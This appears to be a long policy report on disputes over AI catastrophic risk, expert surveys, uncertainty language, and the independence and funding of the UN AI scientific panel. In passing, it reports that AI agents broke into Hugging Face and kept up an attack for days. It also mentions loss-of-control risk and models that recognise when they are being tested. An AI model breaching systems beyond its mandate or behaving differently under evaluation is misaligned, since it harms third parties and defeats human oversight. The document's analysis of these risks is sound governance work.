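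In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), LeCun called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He expects more capable machines to come from systems that learn how the physical world works, and thinks engineers can build objectives and guardrails into them from the start. When Hinton suggested in August 2025 that AI should have something like a mother's instincts towards people, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own proposal. Both men want concern for humans built in, but LeCun treats this as an engineering task, while Hinton says he does not know how to do it.

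Opinions range well beyond these three. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with present methods would certainly kill us, because developers can neither inspect its plans nor fix its goals. *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (陈, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS the chance of doomsday in 2030 was 0%.

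Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to differing expectations about the three conditions for loss of control: an AI system's goals, capability and surroundings. LeCun's argument is mainly about capability. He could be right that language models will never match human intelligence and still underestimate the near-term danger, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need human-level intelligence. Other sceptics rely on monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The breach weakens their case, because OpenAI took days to notice it. But causing human extinction would require far greater abilities than any system has shown.

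### Will AI spread like earlier technologies?

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting them. Invention can be fast while adoption remains slow, because organisations have to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and work out who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control by ordinary means, such as limited permissions, monitoring and fail-safes. They also think companies will be reluctant to give important tasks to a system they cannot predict.

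The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI seems at first to contradict them. It described AI as the first technology "to compress adoption from decades into months", and noted that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. But later in the same report, it pointed out that electricity reached factories decades before productivity clearly rose, because owners had to redesign them around electric motors.

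Bengio and colleagues report that Americans have taken up general-purpose AI faster than they did the internet or the personal computer. Yet reported use ranges from 18% in the US information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. These findings are compatible, because trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a business.

Productivity figures cannot yet settle the disagreement. Economists describe a "J-curve", in which a new technology brings little measurable gain at first, while firms pay for training and reorganisation, and larger gains later. One would expect weak figures today whether AI will matter a great deal in ten years or never matter much.

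The UN panel cites a large exercise in which economists, AI researchers and forecasters estimated AI's effect on US productivity. The median estimate was about 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9% to 2% if AI advanced rapidly. The panel calls this figure AI's contribution to growth in its main text but total growth, a different quantity, in a footnote. Most of the disagreement remained even when participants assumed the same rate of AI progress, because they mainly disagreed about how labour markets would absorb AI.

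Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for risks that depend on wide use, such as mass unemployment, and is less reassuring about accidents inside the companies that build AI. Slow adoption by hospitals or banks would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which began in a developer's own test.

### Does future catastrophe distract from present harms?

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of doom and sales hype both exaggerate what AI can do. They think the exaggeration draws attention away from surveillance, discrimination and the exploitation of workers. The Umeå researchers made a similar but milder complaint when they asked why the UN panel gave catastrophic risk so much prominence.

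Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they showed news headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about it but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which still concerned them more than catastrophe did.

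That is good evidence about readers, but governments and expert panels face tighter limits on what they can cover. A two-day meeting has time for only so many topics, and the International AI Safety Report dropped bias and privacy when it narrowed its scope to emerging risks. The distraction argument is therefore more convincing about agendas and budgets than about public opinion. Some measures avoid the conflict. For example, a register of AI incidents could record both a discriminatory hiring tool and an escaped agent.

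### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses for researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

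The group asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. The question also covers futures in which people survive but never regain control of their affairs.

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answers. In the 2023 survey, researchers who were asked how likely this outcome was from any AI advance gave a median of 5%. Others, who were asked only about cases where humans failed to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second question covers only some of the cases in the first, so its probability should not be higher.

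The 2024 respondents also gave very different dates for similar achievements. They put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance on the automation of every occupation by 2098.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, runs a standing panel of experts. It began in 2025 with roughly 340 people from computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. In April and May 2026, the institute asked panellists how likely it was that most of them would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 80%. If AGI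 arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The institute also asked in late spring about an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's article *Bloomberg* reports that Bloomberg considered the institute's surveys the best available guide to whether AI will kill us all, and concluded that it probably won't, but that the odds remain worryingly high. In the institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%.

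The research group MIT FutureTech used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts from 37 countries took part in three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses (less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina) or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

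| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 published researchers | Extinction or comparable loss of power, with no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | AI specialists and superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Medians 3% and 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Standing panel of experts | Agreement before 2100 that AGI exists | Median 80% |
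| MIT FutureTech, late 2025 | 272 experts | A catastrophe by 2030, as defined above | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

A headline that "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" could mean human extinction or losses on the scale of a severe hurricane.

### Who answers, and what a median hides

A survey can misrepresent experts because of who was invited and who chose to reply. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it sampled from. These researchers know the newest models best, but their careers, and sometimes the value of their shares, depend on those models, so it is hard to say which way their absence shifts the result.

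The response rate was 10%, so the group also cannot know what most of the invited researchers think. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, or sceptics may have replied to counter them. According to Portfolio, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the extinction question gave a probability of at least 10%. That is about 760 people, or just under 4% of the addresses the group wrote to. The survey shows that hundreds of AI researchers see a serious risk, but not that half of all AI researchers do.

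The timing of a survey also matters. AI Impacts collected its answers about 21 months before it published them, and long before the breach of July 2026. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, after weeks of alarming headlines. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, while 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Even if Cybernews had picked its 103 respondents at random, the margin of error would be almost 10 percentage points.

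A median is the middle answer, so it gives little information about the other answers. Two panels of nine experts can both have a median of 10% even if the first agrees and the second is deeply split. Everyone on the first panel might put the risk at 10%, while on the second four say 1%, one says 10% and four say 50%. The means, 10% and about 24%, show some of the difference.

AI Impacts' results look more like the second panel. About half the respondents gave less than 10%, while 26% gave at least 25%. The median is useful because a few extreme answers cannot move it much. A minister who thinks any of the experts might be right should pay more attention to the mean, because it reflects the views of those who see a high risk. The best solution is to publish the whole distribution.

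*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that forecasters have no past extinctions by AI to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk. That is a good reason not to treat an estimate of 10% as a measurement in a cost-benefit formula. The surveys are still useful as a record of how much experts disagree. Without them, a government would have to guess this from whichever experts get the most press coverage.

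### Three ways to report a dispute

When its members disagree, an expert body can limit its report to the text they agree on, describe the dispute alongside the agreed findings, or let some members sign a dissent.

The UN panel mostly used agreed text when it discussed loss of control. It wrote that as people give systems greater agency, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly". It did not add that some experts consider a catastrophic loss of control implausible, although its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. Its economics chapter handles disagreement much better, giving forecasts for the rise in output that range from under 1% to tenfold and explaining some of the assumptions behind them.

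Bengio and colleagues wrote in the International AI Safety Report that "expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly." They gave the sceptics' reasons, which are that AI may never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will stop it. They cited six works that treat human extinction as plausible and four that do not, but did not say how many of their own contributors held each view.

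Neither assessment contains a signed dissent. A well-known example of one is the appendix that the physicist Richard Feynman wrote under his own name for the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. He reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from engineers and the lower ones from managers. Wording that everyone at the space agency could accept would probably have hidden this disagreement.

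A signed dissent makes it clear who disagrees and why. But with a body like the UN panel, a government that dislikes a finding could quote one dissenter and ignore the other 39 members, or press one of its own citizens on the panel to dissent. The panel could avoid most of these problems by publishing how many members rejected a finding and their reasons, but not their names.

### The IPCC's two scales

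Climate scientists use set terms for uncertainty. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report on Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties* (2010) tells authors to judge their confidence in a finding separately from the likelihood of an outcome.

Confidence depends on the evidence, which authors rate as limited, medium or robust, and on the agreement between sources, which they rate as low, medium or high. They combine these into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence. Likelihood is a probability expressed in words:

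| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence is different from likelihood. For example, someone who has examined a coin can have very high confidence that heads is about as likely as not. Authors normally use a likelihood term only when they have high or very high confidence in the evidence behind it.

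The IPCC's scale can be illustrated with the claim that AI will kill all humans within ten years. No expert body has rated this claim, so the ratings here are only an example. The evidence is limited, consisting of laboratory experiments, a few real incidents that people stopped, and theory. Agreement is low, with opinions ranging from Huang's to Yudkowsky's. Confidence in the claim would therefore be low or very low, and authors would normally not state a likelihood.

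If an AI panel used Hinton's 10%, it could call the outcome "very unlikely". Many ministers would then move on to the next item, although Feynman's engineers regarded a 1 in 100 risk as serious for a crew of seven. "Low confidence" could also mislead, since it describes weak evidence rather than a small danger. A panel that borrowed these likelihood and confidence scales would need to print numbers beside the words and describe how bad the outcome would be.

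### The dispute over apocalyptic language

On 21 September 2026, the day the UN panel released its brief on the Hugging Face breach, several panel members spoke at an event in New York. The news agency AFP asked them about Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had written that AI developers sincerely think their work "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Joëlle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, replied that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa said that for too long people had talked about AI risk as if either everyone would die or the risk hardly mattered. She called the truth "far more nuanced" and said the debate was turning into ideology. Both remarks appear in The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

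Bengio distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from the evidence, where experts still disagree. He said the trouble with shouting is that someone else can shout too, and he wanted a rational global discussion that included how severe the risks are. He objected to how people argued, but did not say the worst outcomes were unfounded. Two days later he told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent".

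News reports blurred this distinction. The headline of 陈's article told Chinese readers that UN experts had refuted the "doomsday theory" of AI, but none of the members quoted in the article had done so.

Coxon's claim is also more cautious than it first sounds, because he wrote only that AI "could" kill everyone, and many researchers in AI Impacts' survey would accept that. His deadline is harder to defend, because the survey's question had no date and the median respondent did not expect machines to outperform people at every task until 2042. The survey also cannot confirm what he said about his former colleagues, because it probably underrepresents the group they belong to.

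The opposite worry is that careful scientists understate severe risks. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues called this "erring on the side of least drama" in *Climate change prediction* (2013). They argued that scientists value restraint and fear looking alarmist more than looking too calm. In 2007, for example, the IPCC excluded possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow from its sea-level projections because it could not yet model them well. Its highest figure for the end of the century was 59 centimetres. In 2013, with some of these changes included, its highest figure was 98 centimetres.

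Coxon made a similar accusation against AI executives, who he said choose sensible phrases for the press and express fear in private. The assessments also show some evidence of understatement. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote "Long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible" above a passage on AI agents. Five months later, hundreds of agents kept up an attack on Hugging Face for days. The writers may have been out of date rather than cautious, since they used evidence published before December 2025 and the models had improved since then. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent test results suggested the median expert on its own panel was substantially underestimating AI progress. But experts who underestimate what AI can do are not necessarily wrong about how dangerous it is.

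The IPCC later found a way to report a severe outcome without exaggerating the evidence for it. In 2021 it projected that the sea would likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out because the behaviour of ice sheets is poorly understood. Governments approved the passage line by line.

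## How independent are the experts?

Joëlle Barral, who told reporters that "investing in fear" does not help, is an executive at Google DeepMind. The Straits Times noted that a research engineer who left the company in July had since warned that it might be too late to stop AI from wiping out humanity. Barral therefore had a professional reason to play down such warnings. But her job cannot fully explain her answer, because Ressa and Bengio, who do not work for technology companies, also criticised this rhetoric at the event.

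Experts can depend on an employer, a government, shares in a company, or data that only companies hold. A professor who owns no shares and takes no orders from a government may still have to rely on whatever test results a developer publishes.

### Panel members with company ties

According to CGTN (2026), Guterres said that the UN panel's members would serve "independent of any government, company or institution". That describes the capacity in which they serve, and most of them keep their ordinary jobs. In the biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, 12 of the 40 work for a company, run one or founded one:

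| Member | Company | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Leads its AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Research director |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce | Chief scientist |
| Andrei Neznamov | Sberbank | Managing director of Human-Centric AI |
| Román Orús | Multiverse Computing | Co-founder and CSO |
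| Tuka Alhanai | Ghamut | Founding partner |
| Awa Bousso Dramé | CoastGIS | Chief executive |
| Vukosi Marivate | Lelapa AI | Co-founder |
| Piotr Sankowski | MIM Solutions | Co-founder |
| Jian Wang | Alibaba Cloud | Founder |
| Maria Ressa | Rappler, a news company | Co-founder |

The biographies do not list shareholdings. Founders usually keep shares, and large technology companies often pay senior staff partly in shares, so several of the 12 probably own some. Others may own none, such as Wang, who has directed Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute, since 2023.

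University researchers can depend on companies too. Oweke points out that industry pays for much AI research, which favours commercial uses over the study of AI's effects on society. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties went further in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, its comment on the EU's scientific panel. It argued that AI providers had spent so much on think tanks and universities that the European Commission could not possibly manage the conflicts of interest. If that were true, almost nobody would be fit to serve. But a grant to someone's department is a much weaker tie than a salary, and a panel can treat the two differently if it knows about both.

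Some experts have interests that do not involve a company. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI and will find it easier to raise money if people take the dangers seriously. Tucker and colleagues observed that the panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members, though they did not doubt those members' integrity.

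### The rules on disclosure and recusal

Governments made the panel's disclosure rule stricter as they negotiated. A June 2025 draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, whereas the final resolution requires them to. But the General Assembly did not require the UN to publish the declarations, and Tucker and colleagues found none in the preliminary report.

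The resolution does not mention recusal, in which a member steps aside from a subject because of a conflict of interest. However, panel members are "experts on mission", a legal status for people who carry out tasks for the UN without joining its staff, so they are covered by the United Nations' older *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002). Under these rules, they may not help manage a business or hold a financial interest in one if they or the business could benefit from their UN position. A member in that situation must give up the financial interest or formally step aside from the matter.

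Suppose the panel is drafting a passage on open models, and one member works for a company that releases them. The rule seems to apply if the member owns shares in the company and the passage could affect its business. It does not apply to a junior researcher without shares, although a future promotion may depend on the company. The Secretary-General decides doubtful cases in consultation with the body that appointed the expert, here the General Assembly. He can ask for a financial statement, but it stays confidential.

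The official commentary, which is not legally binding, weakens the duty by adding that experts should step aside "if practicable". It also accepts that most experts on mission are part-time and have other jobs. Panel members need those jobs, since the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes membership as unpaid. The regulations forbid members to accept payment from governments or private sources for their UN work. This rule presumably does not cover an ordinary salary, because hardly anyone could serve if it did. But a company that lets an employee attend panel meetings during working hours is still paying for that time.

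### Chief executives as witnesses

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei run AI companies, so their interests are obvious. Critics usually charge that such executives warn of danger to win rules that favour their own companies. In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of attempting "regulatory capture". LeCun then worked at Meta, which stood to lose from restrictions on open models.

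*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broad definition of regulatory capture as the process by which special interests affect "state intervention in any of its forms". Critics usually use the term more narrowly, to mean that a regulator ends up serving the industry instead of the public. Licensing is the standard example. A licence that cost $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. The larger company might welcome the fee if it drove the smaller one out of the market.

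Companies can reply that warnings also harm their business, because they frighten customers and give governments a reason to intervene. Tucker and colleagues report that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. A company that calls its products dangerous makes such orders easier to justify, whatever prompted this one. Commercial interest also cannot explain why Bengio and Hinton, who do not run AI companies, give similar warnings.

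Altman's record does not fit well either with the charge that AI companies want licensing to keep out competitors. In May 2023 he proposed to a US Senate committee that an agency license the most powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. A company with that motive would hardly have stopped supporting licences as it grew larger. At the Security Council in September 2026, Bengio called for licensing, while the two executives asked for tests, standards and incident reporting.

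Research on regulatory capture in AI supports a different worry, that companies may shape the rules in their own favour. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mainly feared that companies would obtain weak rules, no rules, or rules that put too much emphasis on some goals and too little on others. Fifteen described agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy, and ten described the capture of academics. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can use safety tests and benchmarks to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. An executive who sincerely asks for common tests could therefore still benefit if governments adopted his own company's tests.

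None of this work measures how much companies have changed AI policy. The interviews record opinions, and *Law Proofing the Future* argues from conditions that make capture likely, such as fast innovation and officials who know less than the industry. Firmer evidence comes from other fields. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee compared almost 1,700 public comments with more than 30 US regulations. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other groups wanted.

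Diplomats can judge each of an executive's statements by whether it serves the company's interests. OpenAI's admission that its agents broke into Hugging Face damaged the company, so it is easy to believe. Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre is a warning, but it could also attract investors, so it needs more independent support. The same test applies to reassuring witnesses, such as LeCun when he worked for Meta.

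### Former employees

People who have left AI companies know how those companies work and no longer answer to them, though some still depend on their former employers. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studied the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, one of which was devoted to insiders' perspectives.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and threatened in its exit papers to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released former staff from the agreements. A government that heard little criticism from former OpenAI employees before then could not tell whether they were satisfied with the company or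 afraid of losing their shares.

Shares can influence a witness even without a threat, because a witness who still owns them loses money if the testimony lowers their value. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his equity had vested, according to an NDTV report of September 2026, so he had less to lose by speaking and had presumably given up money to leave. That is a reason to think he is sincere, but it does not make his forecast of human extinction more accurate. Former employees may also have grievances, or new jobs at organisations that campaign on AI risk, and their inside knowledge soon goes out of date.

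Confidentiality agreements may also allow a witness to give an opinion but not to share the documents behind it. California's 2025 law on large AI developers protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not list the Security Council among the protected recipients.

### A promise to take no instructions

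Experts on mission sign a promise "not to seek or accept instructions" about their duties from any government or other outside source. They also have legal protection. In the 1980s Romania stopped one of its citizens, Dumitru Mazilu, from travelling to Geneva to work on a UN report about human rights and young people. The International Court of Justice advised in 1989 that his protections as an expert on mission applied even against his own country. In 1999 it advised that Param Cumaraswamy, a UN investigator from Malaysia, was immune from lawsuits there over remarks he had made to a magazine.

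The promise and the immunity protect experts best against open orders and lawsuits. They help less when a government influences who becomes an expert. The Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments, and the biographies do not indicate which members governments nominated. In Algeria, the University of Jijel's *Call for applications Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* asked candidates to have a ministry validate their applications before submitting them. No member is listed under Algeria, so the ministry's check did not shape the final 40, but it could have stopped a critic of the government from applying.

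Several members also hold state jobs or official appointments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and because he helps to advise on his government's AI policy, he knows it without being given instructions. Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission and works at Sberbank, the state-owned bank to which Ukraine objected. Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Leslie Teo works for AI Singapore, a national programme. Although Lu and Neznamov made the same promise, Lu can probably criticise her government with less risk than Neznamov can criticise his.

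The regulations also require experts to avoid public statements that reflect badly on their independence and impartiality. A government that disliked Bengio's call for licensing could complain that it broke this rule. The UN would have to decide whether it did, which would leave the experts dependent on the organisation that is supposed to protect them.

### Who pays for the panel

The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from "existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. The panel's preliminary report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund that grew out of the fortune of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The secretariat wrote that without these donors the panel "would not have been able to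 carry out its responsibilities".

The resolution calls for contributions to be made public. The panel published the donors' names but, as Tucker and colleagues noted, not the amounts, any conditions, or which contributions were money and which were in kind. Readers cannot tell whether the four donors gave similar sums or one paid for nearly everything.

None of the three donor governments leads in frontier AI, so they have little reason to shield American or Chinese developers from criticism. They may have more reason to want a strong role for the UN. According to the United Nations, Spain helped lead the negotiations that created the panel and offered to host its first in-person meeting. The panel's description of a UN-based platform as "one promising option" would suit a government that wanted such a role, but there is no evidence that a donor asked for it. Four panel members come from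 the donor countries: Matsuo from Japan, Orús from Spain, and Nickel and Bernhard Schölkopf from Germany.

A donor could have more influence over the secretariat than over the scientists. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's staff and also supplies the two people who handle fundraising and logistics. Oweke describes UN bodies competing for a shrinking pool of donations, which gives them a reason to keep donors happy. However, grantees do not always defer to their donors. Tech Policy Press published an article by Tucker and colleagues criticising the panel's reliance on Omidyar money, and disclosed below the article that it had received Omidyar grants.

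### Evidence that companies control

Even a panel with no conflicts of interest may depend on AI companies for its evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that these companies largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mainly see the data developers choose to share. It concluded that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

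Selective sharing can mislead even if every published number is correct. If a developer runs ten tests and releases only the eight that its model passed, outsiders will see a perfect record. The panel's report is open to this problem, and Tucker and colleagues complained that it relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Their complaint is fairest for figures such as the share of code that Google's chief executive said AI had written. They also objected to the use of METR's estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling. METR does its own measurements and has said that it takes no payment from developers for evaluations, but it needs their cooperation to test unreleased models. The panel could help readers by stating beside each figure who produced it and who checked it.

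Outside evaluators can have several levels of access:

- They can send questions or tasks to a model and study its answers. This is enough to test whether it can find software flaws or help with a laboratory procedure.
- They can use a version without the usual safeguards, which lets them measure what an attacker could do after getting past those safeguards.
- They can examine the model's weights and activations, the numbers that make it up and those it produces as it works.
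- They can read the developer's records, including training methods, internal test results and logs of what its agents did.

Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested leading models before release under voluntary agreements. Some developers have given the institutes models with fewer safeguards, or unpublished details of how the safeguards work. The institutes can check a company's claims about dangerous capabilities and look for ways around its safeguards. But no British or US federal law gives them a general right to inspect a frontier model, so a developer can refuse, allow little time for testing or withhold a model that it uses only internally.

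Access to activations matters more as models learn to recognise tests. Researchers can train a program called a classifier to estimate from a model's activations whether the model is being honest. The UN panel noted that outsiders could check such a classifier on a closed model only if developers gave trusted evaluators deeper access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) and argued that auditors also need documents about how a company built and tested its model.

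The Hugging Face breach shows why records matter. By testing the finished models, an institute could have learned that they were good at hacking, but not what OpenAI's agents had been doing since May.

Deeper access can come with restrictions on what evaluators may publish. For its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR received unusually detailed information from OpenAI, including the model's written reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this, so readers could take it into account, though they had no way to tell whether anything had been cut.

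### Which remedy fixes which problem?

| Remedy | Employers and shares | Governments | Data held by companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Lets readers see ties but does not remove them | Reveals state jobs, nominations and donations | Adds no data, but can show who produced it |
| Recusal | Keeps members away from subjects in which they have a stake | Could apply to passages about a member's own government | No help, and may exclude people who know the systems |
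| Mixed panels | Let rivals challenge one another | Make it hard for one state to dominate | Provide inside knowledge, but members may not share secrets |
| Public funding | Reduces reliance on company grants | Increases reliance on governments unless many contribute | Pays for tests but cannot compel access |
| Legal rights of access | No help | Depend on the government that enforces them | Give evaluators models and records without the company's consent |

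Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and other bodies offer models. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. At the IPCC, a standing committee reviews confidential declarations. A public database like the European Medicines Agency's suits the UN panel best, because critics can check whether a conflict was relevant. The database also protects the scientists. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report even when the panel is fully competent.

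Recusal works better for some subjects than others. The four members employed by large American technology companies could leave a discussion of market concentration, and the other 36 could write the passage. But the four could hardly recuse themselves from everything that affects AI companies, since that is most of the report. The EU solved this by excluding AI providers' employees from its panel, but this also ruled out people with current experience of building the systems.

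The UN panel allows no more than two members per affiliation, so a single employer can fill at most 5% of its seats. But the rule does not limit the industry's total share, because 20 companies with two members each could fill every seat. Rival companies may disagree about open models but agree that regulation should be light.

Tucker and colleagues want governments to pay into a common pool, so that no donor's money supports a particular report. Funding the panel from the UN's regular budget would spread the cost over every member state. It would also make the panel depend partly on the United States, which owes 22% of that budget and voted against appointing the panel's members.

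Only a legal right of access would end experts' reliance on developers' goodwill. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The UN panel has no such power and would have to rely on regulators to share their findings, which may be confidential. In the meantime, its members could publish their own declarations of interest, since the 2002 regulations don't forbid it.

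## Has testimony on AI changed what governments do?

A government can hear independent experts with good evidence and still decide for other reasons. If it acts a few weeks after the experts speak, the cause may be their testimony, but it could also be a cyberattack in the news, a rival's move or a plan officials made months earlier.

Several kinds of evidence can suggest that testimony influenced a policy. The drafters of an official text may cite the experts, which shows they knew of the testimony, though they may have added the citation after deciding. They may also adopt the experts' wording, which is stronger evidence if the wording is unusual. People who took part in the process may say the experts changed the outcome. These participants know most about what happened, but a minister can thank a witness out of politeness.

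Testimony cannot have influenced a decision made before officials heard it. For later decisions, finding no sign of influence is weaker evidence that there was none, because officials pick up ideas without recording where they came from.

Most of the outcomes that followed testimony on AI oblige nobody to do very much:

| Date | Outcome | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies can choose whether to sign, but the AI Act binds them either way |
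| 8 September 2026 | Co-chairs' summary of the first Global Dialogue | Nothing |
| 21 September 2026 | Declaration on frontier AI by 22 political leaders | Nothing |
| 25 September 2026 | US-China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments promised to talk, with no penalty if they don't |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord with six technology companies | The companies promised controls and audits that no court can enforce |
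| November 2026 | Informal expert group in the Security Council | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Russian resolution on access to AI, approved in a General Assembly committee | Nothing, even if the full Assembly adopts it |

### What Geneva took from the panel

The UN panel was prominent at the first Global Dialogue. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists an hour for it in the plenary on 6 July, straight after the opening ceremony and before the governments' debate. Few delegations can have had time to change a national position because of the panel's report, which it had published only five days earlier.

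At the launch of the UN AI panel's report on 1 July, Bengio said that "intelligence gives power", according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). Soon afterwards in Geneva, Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, told reporters that "intelligence always comes with power" and credited the panel's co-chair, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. She clearly borrowed the wording, but she used it in an introductory remark and made no decision based on it.

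Governments spoke more about their own priorities than about the panel's findings. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's representative, Roberto Viola, stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. He was supporting the panel's existence, which is easier than acting on its findings. Katie Strickland, the White House adviser sent by the United States, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty.

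EJIL:Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the written statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law. Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights. The statements contained very little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security. In the article's view, access to AI technology was the only recurring theme that could lead to real commitments.

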